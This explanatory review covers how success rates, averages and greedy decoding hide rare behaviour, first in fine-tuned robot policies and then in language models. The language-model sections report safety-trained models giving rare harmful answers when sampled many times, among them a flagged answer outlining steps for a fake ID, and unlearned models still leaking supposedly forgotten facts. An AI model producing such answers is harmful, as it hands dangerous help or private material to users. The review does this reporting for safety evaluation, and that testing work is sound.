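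These results may help explain why Chi and colleagues saw an even split on Push-T. Chi and colleagues showed one selected version of one policy, and two of the ten policies that Zhang and colleagues trained also used both directions. Later training can change how often a policy uses each mode, so a tester should check the modes again after fine-tuning.

### How averages over policies hide collapse

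Robotics papers usually average their results over several seeds, which can make a set of one-sided policies look balanced. Suppose five of ten policies turn the block clockwise in 97.6% of runs, and the other five turn it counterclockwise just as often. The average over all ten is exactly 50% each way, although every policy strongly favors one direction. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by finding each policy's preferred direction, then averaging the shares of runs that go in that direction.

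Averaging several policies' results can make the policies look less one-sided than they are individually. In Rotate QR Code, a task with four modes, the average mode shares across three standard policies are 57.8%, 35.6%, 6.7% and 0%. The total variation distance between these average shares and an even split is 43%, while the individual policies' distances from an even split average 49%.

Averaging over starting positions causes the same problem. *Towards Diverse Behaviors* (2024), which describes a set of robot tasks for measuring variety, points out that a policy can look varied even if it always does one thing from one starting position and something else from another. The paper's measure of variety therefore compares runs from the same starting position, and it is zero if the robot always does the same thing from there.

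Pan and colleagues recorded 1,000 runs of each policy in a kitchen task and counted the different orders in which the robot did its jobs. The regression policy showed about as many orders as the flow-matching policy, although it always produces the same action for the same observation. Its variety came from differences in what it observed. To find out whether a policy has several modes, a tester therefore has to repeat the same situation with different noise.

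### Does it matter if a policy loses modes?

In their tests, both Pan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues found that standard policies often have one dominant mode, even in symmetric situations, but they disagree about whether this is a problem. Pan and colleagues argue that a robot needs only one action that works and doesn't have to reproduce everything the demonstrators did. Their benchmark scores support this for the tasks they tested.

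Zhang and colleagues argue that alternatives become essential when something blocks the preferred route. This is plausible, but their main tests don't measure it, because every mode was possible in all of them. Restoring modes also lowered the success rate on Rotate QR Code from 86.7% to 73.3%, partly because the recovered mode worked in only two of the five runs that used it.

There is more direct evidence that variety helps when software chooses among several proposed actions. If ten proposals all aim at the same grasp, choosing the best one gains little. In a simulated truck-unloading task, Chew Chia and colleagues recorded several actions per observation and trained a policy on them. Its samples were more varied than those of a policy trained on standard data, and choosing the best of several worked substantially better. The success rate of single runs also went up.

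So losing a mode may not lower a policy's benchmark score but may still matter later, when the robot's surroundings or software change. Someone comparing two versions of a policy may also want to know that the behavior changed, even if both versions succeed equally often.

### When a mean action is enough

A dominant mode doesn't prove that the others are gone. If a mode has probability $p$, the chance of missing it in 50 independent runs is $(1-p)^{50}$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 5.8%. So each of the eight policies that turned the block the same way in all 50 runs could still have up to about a 5.8% chance of turning it the other way, at 95% confidence. On Rotate QR Code, where each policy had only 15 runs, the limit for a mode that never appeared is about 18%.

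The test with 256 noise draws puts a tighter limit on the probability of other modes. For three of the ten Push-T policies, every draw produced an action closest to the same demonstrated sequence, so all other modes together had at most about 1.2% of the probability at that observation. This is good evidence of a strong preference, but a robot that faced the same situation 10,000 times could still do something else about 100 times.

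The mean action predicted ordinary performance well where samples formed a single cluster. In tests by Pan and colleagues, using it lowered performance by only two to four percentage points. Jia and colleagues point out that much of a typical task offers no real choice of route. A mean should do little harm in those parts of the task.

The mean of the routes can fail where they divide. In the navigation task, Jia and colleagues found that a deterministic policy frequently got stuck near an obstacle, which they attributed to averaging the routes.

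*You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) proposes searching for a fixed noise vector that makes a trained policy perform better than random noise does. If a robot always starts from that vector and adds no fresh noise later, it has only one action for each observation, and a tester should examine that action rather than the mean over random noise.

Neither the mean action nor 50 runs without a jam can rule out that a policy jams its pusher in one run out of 1,000. A tester would need about 3,000 runs without a jam to conclude, with 95% confidence, that it jams less than once in 1,000 runs.

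## What can success rates and average actions miss when a robot policy is fine-tuned?

Robot developers often train a policy on demonstrations and then fine-tune it with reinforcement learning. The robot attempts the task and receives a reward, and the software makes well-rewarded actions more likely. This usually raises the success rate, but it can also remove most of the ways the policy previously did the task without lowering the success rate.

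### Why rewards favor one mode

Suppose a policy has two routes to its goal. It takes the first with probability $p$, and the routes earn average rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$. The expected reward is

$$pR_1 + (1-p)R_2$$

This is a straight line in $p$, so unless the two rewards are equal, the best policy always takes the route with the higher reward. The rewards can differ even if both routes always succeed and so have the same success rate. Many training methods discount later rewards, for example by 1% per step. If the robot gets a reward of 1 on reaching the goal, a 100-step route is worth 0.37 and a 120-step route only 0.30.

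Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, describe how this happens gradually. Each update pushes the policy toward a reweighted version of itself:

$$p_{\text{target}}(x) \propto p_{\text{old}}(x)\,e^{A(x)}$$

Here $A(x)$ is the advantage, a score for how much better a sample did than the others. Suppose the first route's advantage is always 0.1 higher and the policy reaches its target every round. The odds in favor of that route then grow by about 10.5% per round. After 50 rounds, even odds become 148 to 1, and the second route's share is 0.7%. The second route then rarely comes up in training, so the software has little chance to learn that this route works.

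The policy can also lose the second route when both routes earn the same reward. The expected reward is then the same for every $p$, so chance differences between training runs can change how often the policy takes each route.

### Measuring success mode by mode

Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, measured how much variety survives this kind of training. They used simulated tasks with known modes and a simple rule that assigns each run to one of them. With $K$ modes, a success rate $SR_i$ within mode $i$, and a share $p_i$ of runs in that mode, they report four measures:

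- Overall success is the share of all runs that succeed.
- Mode-averaged success is $\frac{1}{K}\sum_i SR_i$, which gives every mode equal weight. A mode that the policy never uses counts as zero.
- Mode coverage is the share of modes with a success rate above a threshold, here 80%.
- Mode entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which measures how evenly the policy uses the modes. Dividing by $\log K$ puts it on a scale from 0 (one mode only) to 1 (all modes equally), which matches the values they report.

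Take two policies that both succeed in 90% of runs on a task with two modes:

| Measure | Uses both modes equally | Uses one mode |
|---|---|---|
| Overall success | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Mode-averaged success | (0.9 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.9 | (0.9 + 0) / 2 = 0.45 |
| Mode coverage at 0.8 | 2 of 2 = 1 | 1 of 2 = 0.5 |
| Mode entropy (0 to 1) | 1 | 0 |

The new measures can also miss changes. Suppose the first policy's second mode falls from 50% of runs to 1%, but still succeeds 90% of the time when it occurs. Mode-averaged success stays at 0.9 and coverage stays at 1, because neither depends on how often the policy uses a mode. Entropy drops to 0.08, but it doesn't measure success, and it is the same for a 60–40 split as for a 40–60 split. To see what changed, a tester needs each mode's share of runs and its success rate.

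### What fine-tuning did to the modes

Longhini and colleagues compared three ways to fine-tune a diffusion policy. DPPO (Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization) changes the weights of the policy's network. The other two methods keep those weights fixed. The residual method trains a small second network to correct each action, and DSRL trains a second network to choose the noise that the policy starts from.

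The table covers three of their tasks. In Lift, a robot arm raises a peg from either of two sides. In Avoid, an arm can get past a set of obstacles in 24 ways. In the walking task, a four-legged robot can go to any of four goals. Each figure is an average over three training runs, with 1,024 test episodes per run.

| Task | Policy | Overall success | Mode-averaged success | Modes solved | Mode entropy |
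|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Before fine-tuning | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0 of 2 | 0.97 |
| Lift | Residual | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 of 2 | 0.00 |
| Lift | DSRL | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.67 of 2 | 0.98 |
| Lift | DPPO | 0.99 | 0.57 | 1 of 2 | 0.05 |
| Avoid | Before fine-tuning | 0.94 | 0.86 | 20 of 24 | 0.63 |
| Avoid | Residual | 0.98 | 0.04 | 1 of 24 | 0.00 |
| Avoid | DSRL | 1.00 | 0.09 | 2 of 24 | 0.01 |
| Avoid | DPPO | 1.00 | 0.26 | 6.33 of 24 | 0.13 |
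| Walking | Before fine-tuning | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0 of 4 | 0.96 |
| Walking | Residual | 0.98 | 0.90 | 3.67 of 4 | 0.90 |
| Walking | DSRL | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1 of 4 | 0.00 |
| Walking | DPPO | 0.99 | 0.32 | 1.33 of 4 | 0.09 |

The clearest case is Avoid, where the residual method raised success from 94% to 98% while the number of routes the policy could reliably use fell from 20 to one. Longhini and colleagues suspect that this happened because the routes differed in length, which favored the shorter ones.

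Fine-tuning didn't always cause collapse. Every method kept both modes on a task called Reach, where an arm can approach a sphere from the left or the right. The residual method kept most of the modes in the walking task but only one in Avoid. Longhini and colleagues conclude that modes are most likely to be lost when the new reward favors different behavior from the demonstrations, or favors some modes over others.

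DPPO's mode-averaged success of 0.57 on Lift is uncertain because half of the score depends on roughly six of the 1,024 episodes. Its entropy of 0.05 corresponds to a share of about 0.6% for the second mode.

The average action would reveal some of these changes but miss others. In a simpler test by Longhini and colleagues, a point starts at the center of a square arena with four goals around it. A policy's average movement is zero whether it splits its attempts equally among all four goals or between only two opposite ones. In one version of this test, policies fine-tuned with DPPO had a success rate of 100% but still used only 2.33 of the four goals on average.

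Other researchers have seen the same pattern. *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025) reports that its standard reinforcement learning baseline tended to settle on a single solution. *CFG-Policy* (2026) warns that optimizing one policy for reward can gradually reduce its variety and make it miss better modes.

As a remedy, Longhini and colleagues propose giving the policy extra reward for keeping its modes distinct. With it, the residual method succeeded in 99% of Lift runs and used both sides equally. The extra reward was less effective in other tests. On Avoid, the best version kept 10 of the original 20 routes, and DPPO still collapsed on Lift. On a kitchen task, DSRL's success rate fell from 99% to 82%. The weight on the extra reward also needs careful tuning, because setting it too high lowers task success.

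### Measuring variety without naming the modes

Outside a simulation, a tester may not know what the modes are. One alternative is to sample many actions in the same situation and measure how far apart they are. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFFT*, draw $K = 64$ action sequences per situation and average the squared distance over all pairs:

$$D = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k<l}\frac{\lVert a_k - a_l\rVert^2}{n}$$

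Here $n$ is the number of values in each sequence. In the test, a sequence has four steps with seven values each, so $n = 28$.

This measure is weak at detecting rare modes. Suppose each action is a single number, either −1 with probability $p$ or +1 with probability $1-p$. Two random samples differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, and the squared distance between them is then 4, so on average

$$D = 8p(1-p)$$

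An even split gives 2, but a 2% mode gives only 0.16, and a 0.1% mode gives 0.008. There is also a 27% chance that none of the 64 samples comes from a 2% mode, in which case $D$ is zero.

Ordinary variation within the modes can hide a new mode. If the actions in each mode have a standard deviation of $s$, they add $2s^2$ to $D$. A policy with one mode and $s = 0.3$ has $D = 0.18$. Suppose fine-tuning makes its movements more precise, so that $s$ falls to 0.1, but also adds a 2% mode at the opposite action. $D$ is then $0.02 + 0.16 = 0.18$, the same as before.

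Distances between actions can also exaggerate variety. Longhini and colleagues point out that a robot arm with spare joints can move its hand along nearly the same path using different joint movements, so they measure variety in the states the robot reaches. A steering network uses a random code to choose the policy's starting noise, and a second network predicts the code from where the robot ends up. If the predictions are good, the policy must be able to do recognizably different things. The score was 0.00 for a policy trained on one mode, 0.58 for two and 1.06 for four. Perfect predictions would give 0.69 for two equally likely modes and 1.39 for four.

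Another option is to compare videos of whole runs. In *ExToken*, Kong, Qing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a large robot model that follows written instructions, and used a pretrained video network to measure how similar its runs were. Similarity rose steadily during training, while success leveled off early. To test whether variety helps training, they collected 1,024 runs at each step, discarded the most similar half and trained on the rest. This worked as well as training on all 1,024, and much better than collecting only 512. Loss of variety during fine-tuning may therefore limit how much more the policy can improve.

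### Constant entropy, collapsing variety

In reinforcement learning, developers often monitor a policy's entropy to detect a loss of variety. Tan and colleagues found that the usual version of this measure doesn't work for image generators that use flow matching.

The entropy of the finished images is too hard to compute, so developers use the entropy of each denoising step. At each step, the software computes a mean $\mu_\theta$ from the network's output and adds random noise of a preset size. The next state has a Gaussian distribution around $\mu_\theta$, and its entropy is

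$$\mathcal{H}_t = \frac{d}{2}\log\left(2\pi e\,\sigma_t^2\,dt\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the image representation and $\sigma_t^2\,dt$ is the variance of the noise added to each one. The network's weights $\theta$ don't appear anywhere in this formula. Training can change where each step goes, but not how much noise the software adds. If every starting noise used to lead to a different room layout and now leads to the same one, the entropy of each step is still exactly the same.

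Tan and colleagues confirmed this during fine-tuning. The entropy stayed constant while variation fell both in the images and in the features that the reward model used to score them. They propose measuring variety in the features of an image-recognition network instead. They tested only image generators, but the algebra also applies to a robot policy that adds a preset amount of noise at each step. Mode entropy doesn't have this problem, because it is calculated from counts of what the robot did.

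### When something blocks the preferred route

Two robot policies can have the same success rate until an unseen barrier blocks one of two routes. Suppose the robot can go back and try again with fresh noise. Within ten attempts, a policy that splits evenly between the routes finds the open one 99.9% of the time, while a policy that takes the open route in only 1% of attempts finds it 9.6% of the time.

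A mode is also useful only if the robot's software can select it. In *From Noise to Control*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on demonstrations with several modes, then added barriers or removed handles. For each task, one demonstrated mode still worked in two of the three altered scenes, and none worked in the third. They gave each method one successful demonstration in the altered scene and measured how well it adapted.

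The researchers searched for starting noise that would make a standard diffusion policy reproduce the new demonstration. The policy's average success rate over four simulated tasks was 54% in the original scenes and 21.5% in the altered ones. On a block-placing task, its success rate fell from 60% to zero in both altered scenes where a demonstrated mode still worked. When a real robot used the policy to open a drawer, it succeeded in all five trials in the original scene, but in three, one and two of five trials in the three altered scenes.

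Zhang, Fu and colleagues attribute the standard policy's failures to the search. A small change in the noise can cause a large, unpredictable change in the movement, which makes it hard to steer the policy toward a particular mode. Their method gives each demonstration a short code, trained so that similar movements have similar codes, and then searches over the codes. It averaged a 92% success rate in the altered scenes and succeeded in every drawer trial. We can't tell from the comparison how often the standard policy failed because it lacked the mode rather than because the search didn't find it.

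DSRL fine-tunes a policy by training only the network that picks the noise, so removing that network restores the original policy, with all its modes and its original success rate. DPPO changes the policy's own weights, so a developer needs a saved copy of the earlier version to get the old modes back.

### Searching for rare or lost modes

A tester can steer sampling toward unusual actions instead of waiting for a rare mode to appear. *Guided Discovery of New Behaviors using Diffusion Policies* (Yu, Sanokowski and Khadiv, 2026) does this using the denoising network's noise estimates, which tend to be larger for actions that are unlikely under the policy. The sampler steers toward actions with moderately large estimates, because these actions should be unusual but still realistic.

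The researchers ranked actions by their distance from the policy's ordinary samples in the same situation, and aimed for the range between the 90th and 98.5th percentiles. Their sampler put 59% of its actions in this range and none above it, while ordinary sampling put 5% in the range. A much simpler method, which generates many actions and keeps unusual ones, did nearly as well, with 55% in the range, but it put 8% above it.

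After sampling, the software repairs the unusual movements in simulation, adds the successful ones to the training data and fine-tunes the policy on them. In a toy task, this process recovered a second mode that was missing from the demonstrations. In the kitchen task, it found sequences of at least four jobs that made up about 1% of the original policy's behavior. It also found a new way to hang a tool, by letting go of it in mid-air.

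Across eight tasks, average success rose from 77.9% to 88.3%, while DPPO reached 79.6%. Most of the gain seems to come from the repair step, because a version without the rare-action sampler still reached 85.7%.

In testing, this kind of search can show that a mode exists, but raw counts from it don't measure the mode's true frequency because the steering changes how often each mode appears. The target band is also much more common than the rarest modes that matter in deployment, since about one ordinary sample in 20 is at least as unusual as an action at the 95th percentile.

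### When concentration is the purpose

Fine-tuning a robot policy to make it better at a task partly means getting it to drop actions that work badly. Li and colleagues argue that their method, RoboFFT, does this. They compared a policy before and after fine-tuning on a task where a robot places a square nut on a peg. At key moments, such as grasping and aligning the nut, the fine-tuned policy's actions were less varied, and a separately trained network rated them more valuable.

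This evidence is narrow because it comes from one successful run, which Li and colleagues selected as representative. They also trained the rating network on data from the policy during fine-tuning, so it may be less reliable for actions that only the original policy would choose. The results on real robots are more convincing. Across four tasks with 20 trials each, successes rose from 36 of 80 before fine-tuning to 75 of 80 after. Li and colleagues didn't measure variety in those trials, so the results show that fine-tuning worked, but not that concentration was the reason.

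One result from Longhini and colleagues also supports concentration. They locked a joint in one leg of the walking robot and fine-tuned it with DSRL, with and without the extra reward for variety. Without that reward, the robot always went to the same goal and succeeded in 98% of runs. With it, the robot kept heading for all four goals, including one that it reached only 2% of the time, and succeeded in 69% of runs. If any goal will do, the robot with less variety is clearly better.

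Whether losing a mode is a problem therefore depends on what the policy did in that mode. Suppose a Push-T policy goes left in 50% of runs, goes right in 40%, and gets stuck in the other 10%. After fine-tuning, it goes left in 97% of runs and knocks the block off the table in 3%. The policy has stopped getting stuck, but it has also lost a useful alternative and gained a way to cause damage. The success rate has risen from 90% to 97% and the entropy has fallen sharply, but neither number distinguishes these three changes.

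Longhini and colleagues define modes as ways of doing the task, so their measures could show the loss of the right-hand route but wouldn't identify the new accident. A tester would also have to sort the failures by type to find it.

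## What does greedy decoding miss in language models?

Repeating a test is much easier with a language model than with a robot. A tester can sample thousands of answers to the same prompt and compare them with the one greedy answer that most safety tests record. Researchers have used sampling to find answers that greedy decoding missed, both in models trained to forget facts and in models trained to refuse harmful requests. But some of the most striking numbers are easy to misread because they may include lucky guesses and mistakes by the judge.

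### Models that seem to have forgotten

Developers sometimes want to remove private data, copyrighted text or dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Retraining from scratch without that material is usually too expensive, so they train the model further to make it forget, which researchers call unlearning. The standard test is to ask the model about the material and check its greedy answers.

Scholten and colleagues instead sampled 1,024 answers per question. One of their test models was a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Each question had a keyword, and any answer containing it counted as a leak. The greedy answers suggested that the model had forgotten the books, but the keywords appeared in its sampled answers.

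Their main figure is that for 38% of the questions, an upper bound on the chance of a leak was above 10%. The bound is the highest leak rate that is still plausible given the samples, at 99% confidence, so it is always above the measured rate. With 1,024 samples, about 80 leaks (7.8% of the answers) are enough to push the bound to 10%. So for more than a third of the questions, a model that seemed to have forgotten everything still gave the keyword in at least about 8% of its answers.

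A second experiment used TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. For one question, Scholten and colleagues compared pairs of unlearning methods with identical greedy scores and found that their sampled answers had very different score distributions. Equal greedy scores can therefore hide a difference, but we can't tell from one question how often that happens.

The score can also be high for an answer that leaks nothing, because it measures how many words the answer shares, in order, with the correct answer. Reisizadeh and colleagues give the example of an invented author who writes historical fiction. An answer that gives the genre as fantasy reveals nothing, yet it scores 0.8 out of 1 because the rest of the sentence matches. Some of the spread in scores may therefore come from wording rather than leaks.

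For two older unlearning methods, the average sampled score on TOFU was about the same as the greedy score, although individual answers varied considerably. Scholten and colleagues therefore suggest adding twice the standard deviation to the mean. If an answer either leaks or doesn't, with probability $p$, this gives

$$p + 2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

A 1% leak rate then scores 0.21 rather than 0.01, so the measure is far more sensitive to rare leaks than the mean. It can also rank models in the wrong order, because a model that leaks half the time scores 1.5 and one that always leaks scores 1.

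Scholten and colleagues also took a request from JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, and sampled 1,024 answers to it from each of three models. For all three models, a classifier rated the sampled answers as more harmful on average than the greedy answer.

Their sampling settings may have hidden the rarest answers. At each step, the software kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability, a setting called top-p 0.9. In the earlier example of a model that starts with "Sure" only 0.1% of the time, the refusal alone has more than 90% of the probability, so the software would discard "Sure" and the harmful answer could never appear.

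### The worst of several answers

An average over samples treats each answer separately, but a user can ask the same question again. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore measure leak@k, the expected score of the most revealing answer out of $k$:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(S_1,\dots,S_k)\bigr]$$

Here $S_1,\dots,S_k$ are the leak scores of $k$ independent answers to the same question. If each answer either leaks or doesn't, with probability $p$, the formula becomes

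$$\text{leak@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model leaks in 1% of samples, the chance of seeing at least one leak is 47% at $k=64$ samples and 72% at $k=128$. If it leaks in 0.1% of samples, the chance is only 6% at $k=64$, so 64 samples will usually miss it.

A tester could draw $k$ answers and keep the worst score, but the result would vary a lot from one attempt to the next. Reisizadeh and colleagues draw $n=200$ answers and, in effect, average over every possible group of $k$ answers among them. If $c$ of the 200 answers leak, the estimate is

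$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of groups with no leak. For graded scores, the result is the average of the formula's values at every possible threshold.

The estimate is correct on average but rough for a single question. Suppose the true leak rate is 1%, so that leak@64 is 47%. The tester expects two leaks among 200 answers, which would give an estimate of 54%. One leak would give 32%, and no leaks, which has a 13% chance of happening, would give zero. Averaging over many questions removes most of this noise. When Reisizadeh and colleagues repeated their TOFU measurement 25 times on 400 questions, the standard deviation was at most 0.007.

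The sampling settings also made a large difference here. With top-p at 0.2, TOFU leaks hardly increased with more samples, even at temperature 1. This is expected because whenever the most likely token has a probability above 20%, the software discards all the others, which makes sampling the same as greedy decoding. With top-p at 1, which keeps every token, leaks increased with more samples even at temperature 0.2.

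### Leaks from a model that never knew

The table shows results on TOFU with temperature 1 and top-p 1. The test model was a small version of Llama 3.2, and a classifier checked whether each answer implied the correct one. GradDiff, NPO, NPO+ENT, BLUR-NPO and LoUK are unlearning methods.

| Model | leak@1 | leak@16 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
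| NPO+ENT | 0.246 | 0.589 | 0.764 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.288 | 0.602 |
| Retrained without the facts | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |

The last row affects how to interpret the others, because even the retrained model appears to leak at least once in 128 samples for 62% of the questions. These leaks are presumably lucky guesses or mistakes by the classifier. Guessing is easy when a question, such as which genre an author writes in, has few plausible answers.

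A score of 0.6 at $k=128$ is therefore no evidence that a model has retained any of the facts. BLUR-NPO and LoUK both score lower than the retrained model, while NPO scores 0.12 higher. This suggests that NPO kept some of the facts, but most of its 0.745 could come from the same guesses. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that current unlearning gives only an illusion of forgetting. Their TOFU results support this for some methods, but a fair test would subtract the score that a model without the knowledge can get by guessing.

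The same problem appears on MUSE-News, which contains questions about BBC news articles. The answer to one question is 669, the new number of bus route 666 to Hel in Poland. Three unlearned models missed this answer under greedy decoding, but all three gave it at least once in 64 samples. So did a model that Reisizadeh and colleagues had retrained without the article.

Scores on MUSE-News also rose steeply. NPO's score went from 0.23 for one answer to 0.94 for the worst of 128, and BLUR-NPO's went from 0.12 to 0.79. These scores measure word overlap, so 0.94 doesn't mean that 94% of the answers leaked.

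The third benchmark, WMDP, covers hazardous knowledge in biology. A model trained with a method called RMU leaked almost nothing in free-form answers at low randomness, but leaked more as researchers sampled more answers at temperature 1. A model trained with another method, NPO, showed no leaks however many answers they sampled, but only because it was badly damaged. It often wrote gibberish, and it chose "Sorry, I don't know the answer" 94% of the time when multiple-choice questions included that option.

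Free-form answers are the better test here because guessing inflates a worst-of-$k$ score on multiple-choice questions. Someone guessing at random among four options has a 90% chance of choosing the right one at least once in eight tries.

### Two ways to stop the leaks

Reisizadeh and colleagues propose a training method called RULE. After ordinary unlearning, RULE samples answers to each question, adds the ones that leak to the material the model should forget, and trains the model again. For TOFU, they drew 20 answers per question and repeated this three times. The whole process took about two hours, compared with ten minutes for the initial unlearning.

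On TOFU, RULE reduced leak@128 to 0.041, far below the 0.622 of the model that never saw the facts, while the model did slightly better than before on questions about authors it was supposed to retain. The resulting model therefore differs from one that never learned the facts. RULE seems to have trained it to avoid the correct answers, including ones that a model without the facts would sometimes produce by chance. That may be ideal for dangerous knowledge, but it is a different goal from undoing the effect of the data.

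RULE was also trained with the same questions and classifier used to test it, which may make the result look better than it is. It helped much less on MUSE-News, where the training and test questions were different. Leak@128 was 0.68, compared with 0.79 for BLUR-NPO, the method it started from. RULE scored slightly worse than BLUR-NPO on single answers (0.15 against 0.12) and on material it should have kept (0.20 against 0.24).

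Scholten and colleagues suggest making the greedy answer more representative by penalizing entropy on questions about the forgotten material. Entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. If the greedy answer is safe and nearly all the probability moves to it, sampling will rarely produce anything else. A second term slightly raises entropy on other questions to keep those answers varied. The software also switches to greedy decoding whenever the model's average confidence in its top tokens exceeds 90%.

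In their tests, variety in answers about the forgotten material fell toward zero as they strengthened the penalty. General ability declined only slightly. At full strength, the penalty lowered the model's utility score from 0.503 to 0.492 in one setup, from 0.503 to 0.469 in another, and from 0.499 to 0.492 in a third.

Reisizadeh and colleagues object that good unlearning should keep answers varied and remove only the sensitive ones. They also point out that the penalty concentrates probability on whatever answer is already most likely, regardless of its meaning, so if that answer leaks sensitive information, the model will leak it more consistently.

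They tested the penalty as NPO+ENT, which leaked slightly more than plain NPO at every $k$ in the table above. But this isn't a full test of the proposal, because they trained a different model with a tenth of the learning rate that Scholten and colleagues used, and their description doesn't mention the switch to greedy decoding. The penalty also seems to have had little effect. If it had worked as intended, the answers to each question would have been nearly identical and extra samples would have added few leaks, but the score still rose from 0.246 to 0.764.

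The objection about variety seems weaker. Few users need varied answers to a question the model is supposed to know nothing about, and Scholten and colleagues found that the second term preserved variety on unrelated questions. The more serious risk is that the most likely answer is itself a leak, and a tester can check for this with greedy decoding.

### Ten thousand answers to each request

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues looked for much rarer answers. They took 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and did not reword them to get around the models' safety training. For each request, they recorded one greedy answer and 10,000 answers at temperature 1 from each of five models. A small language model scored every answer on a five-step scale from 0 to 1, and they counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

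| Model | Greedy answer harmful | At least one of 10,000 harmful | Judge error rate that could explain this alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 1 in 1,900 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 1 in 7,400 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 1 in 9,800 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 1 in 32,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 1 in 51,000 |

The first two columns of percentages are shares of requests. The last column is a calculation from those shares, explained below.

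Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy answer to five requests, but about 230 requests had at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples. A tester who used only greedy decoding would have missed nearly all of these requests.

The 74% is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, not the share of answers that were harmful. A request with one harmful answer counts the same as a request with 5,000. If each request in the 74% had produced exactly one, the model would have given about 230 harmful answers out of 3.13 million, or about 1 in 13,500. The true rate must be higher, because some requests produced harmful answers much more often. In a separate test of 100 of the requests, 11 produced one within the first 100 samples. Most of the others probably need hundreds or thousands of samples.

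Some of the answers that counted as harmful may also have been mild. In the judge's instructions, scores between the two extremes mean partial help. One answer that scored 0.75 gave general steps for making a fake ID, after a warning that it was illegal.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured a more common kind of variation, in which a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers the same borderline prompt. The average flip rate was 19.4% at temperature 1 and 7.8% at temperature 0, so even greedy decoding didn't always give the same result. Testing each prompt once put 7.6% of prompts in the wrong category. That error rate is useful for judging how a model usually responds, but it is of little use for a prompt that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000.

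### What happens when the judge is sometimes wrong

Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. This would be an excellent judge for most purposes. But over 10,000 samples, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

The judge alone would make 63% of the requests look as if they could produce harmful answers, which is almost exactly the figure for Qwen2.5-7B.

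The last column of the table reverses this calculation, showing how often the judge would have to be wrong to produce each result if the model never gave a harmful answer, assuming the error rate is the same for every request. For Olmo, the judge can have wrongly flagged at most about 1 in 51,000 answers, because a higher error rate would have produced a result above 17.9%. If the judge were equally accurate for Llama-3.1-8B, its errors would explain only about 18% of requests, far less than the observed 74%.

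However, a judge can be less accurate for one model than for another. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges, including the one from StrongREJECT, on 5.3 million answers. The measured harm rates differed by up to 24% between the judges, depending on the model. They also cite earlier work in which a judge gave more false alarms for models with a particular safety defense. Errors alone could explain the Llama-3.1-8B result only if the judge were wrong about seven times as often as the limit for Olmo. That doesn't seem impossible, given how rare both errors would be.

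False alarms matter most when the behavior is rare. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is harmful, and the judge catches every harmful answer but also flags one harmless answer in 1,000. It will flag about 11 answers in 10,000, and only one of them will be harmful. If 10% of the answers were harmful, 99% of the same judge's flags would be correct.

This may explain why two checks of judges reached different conclusions. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), two people graded 400 answers that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged, including the riskiest cases, where the judge had flagged only one answer among several. False alarms often affected sampling less than greedy decoding, because most of the sampled sets contained more than one harmful answer. But the test used prompts designed to make models misbehave, which commonly produce harmful answers. The result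 doesn't carry over to requests that produce one flagged answer in 10,000.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined the usual rule that a test counts as a failure if the judge flags any sampled answer. For one method that draws many answers, a single flag was very weak evidence that the model had given a harmful answer. Correcting for false alarms substantially lowered several methods' reported rates. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request before drawing a conclusion.

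Requiring at least five flagged answers works well against random errors. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least two false alarms in 10,000 samples is 26%, and the chance of at least five is only 0.4%. But the rule also usually misses a request that truly produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples, because that request has the same 0.4% chance of reaching five. The rule doesn't help much with systematic errors, because a judge that misreads a certain kind of refusal will misread it every time.

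People could instead read the flagged answers, which Beyer and colleagues recommend, especially for tests with many samples. Angell and colleagues found flagged answers from Olmo for only about 56 requests, so someone could check at least one answer for each in an afternoon. They acknowledge that judges make mistakes and can also miss harmful answers. Until someone checks the flagged answers, the percentages in the table are best read as the share of requests with at least one flagged answer.

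### Measuring without a judge

Testers don't need a judge when they know exactly which text they are looking for, such as when they check whether a model will reproduce a passage from its training data. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes two ways to measure this. The greedy test gives the model the start of the passage and checks whether its continuation matches the original exactly. The other multiplies the probabilities of the passage's tokens to get the exact chance that sampling will reproduce it.

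Greedy decoding and sampling can disagree in either direction. If a model gives each of the next 50 correct tokens in a passage a probability of 90%, greedy decoding reproduces all of them, but sampling does so only about 0.5% of the time. In the earlier example, greedy decoding missed a text that appeared in 40% of samples.

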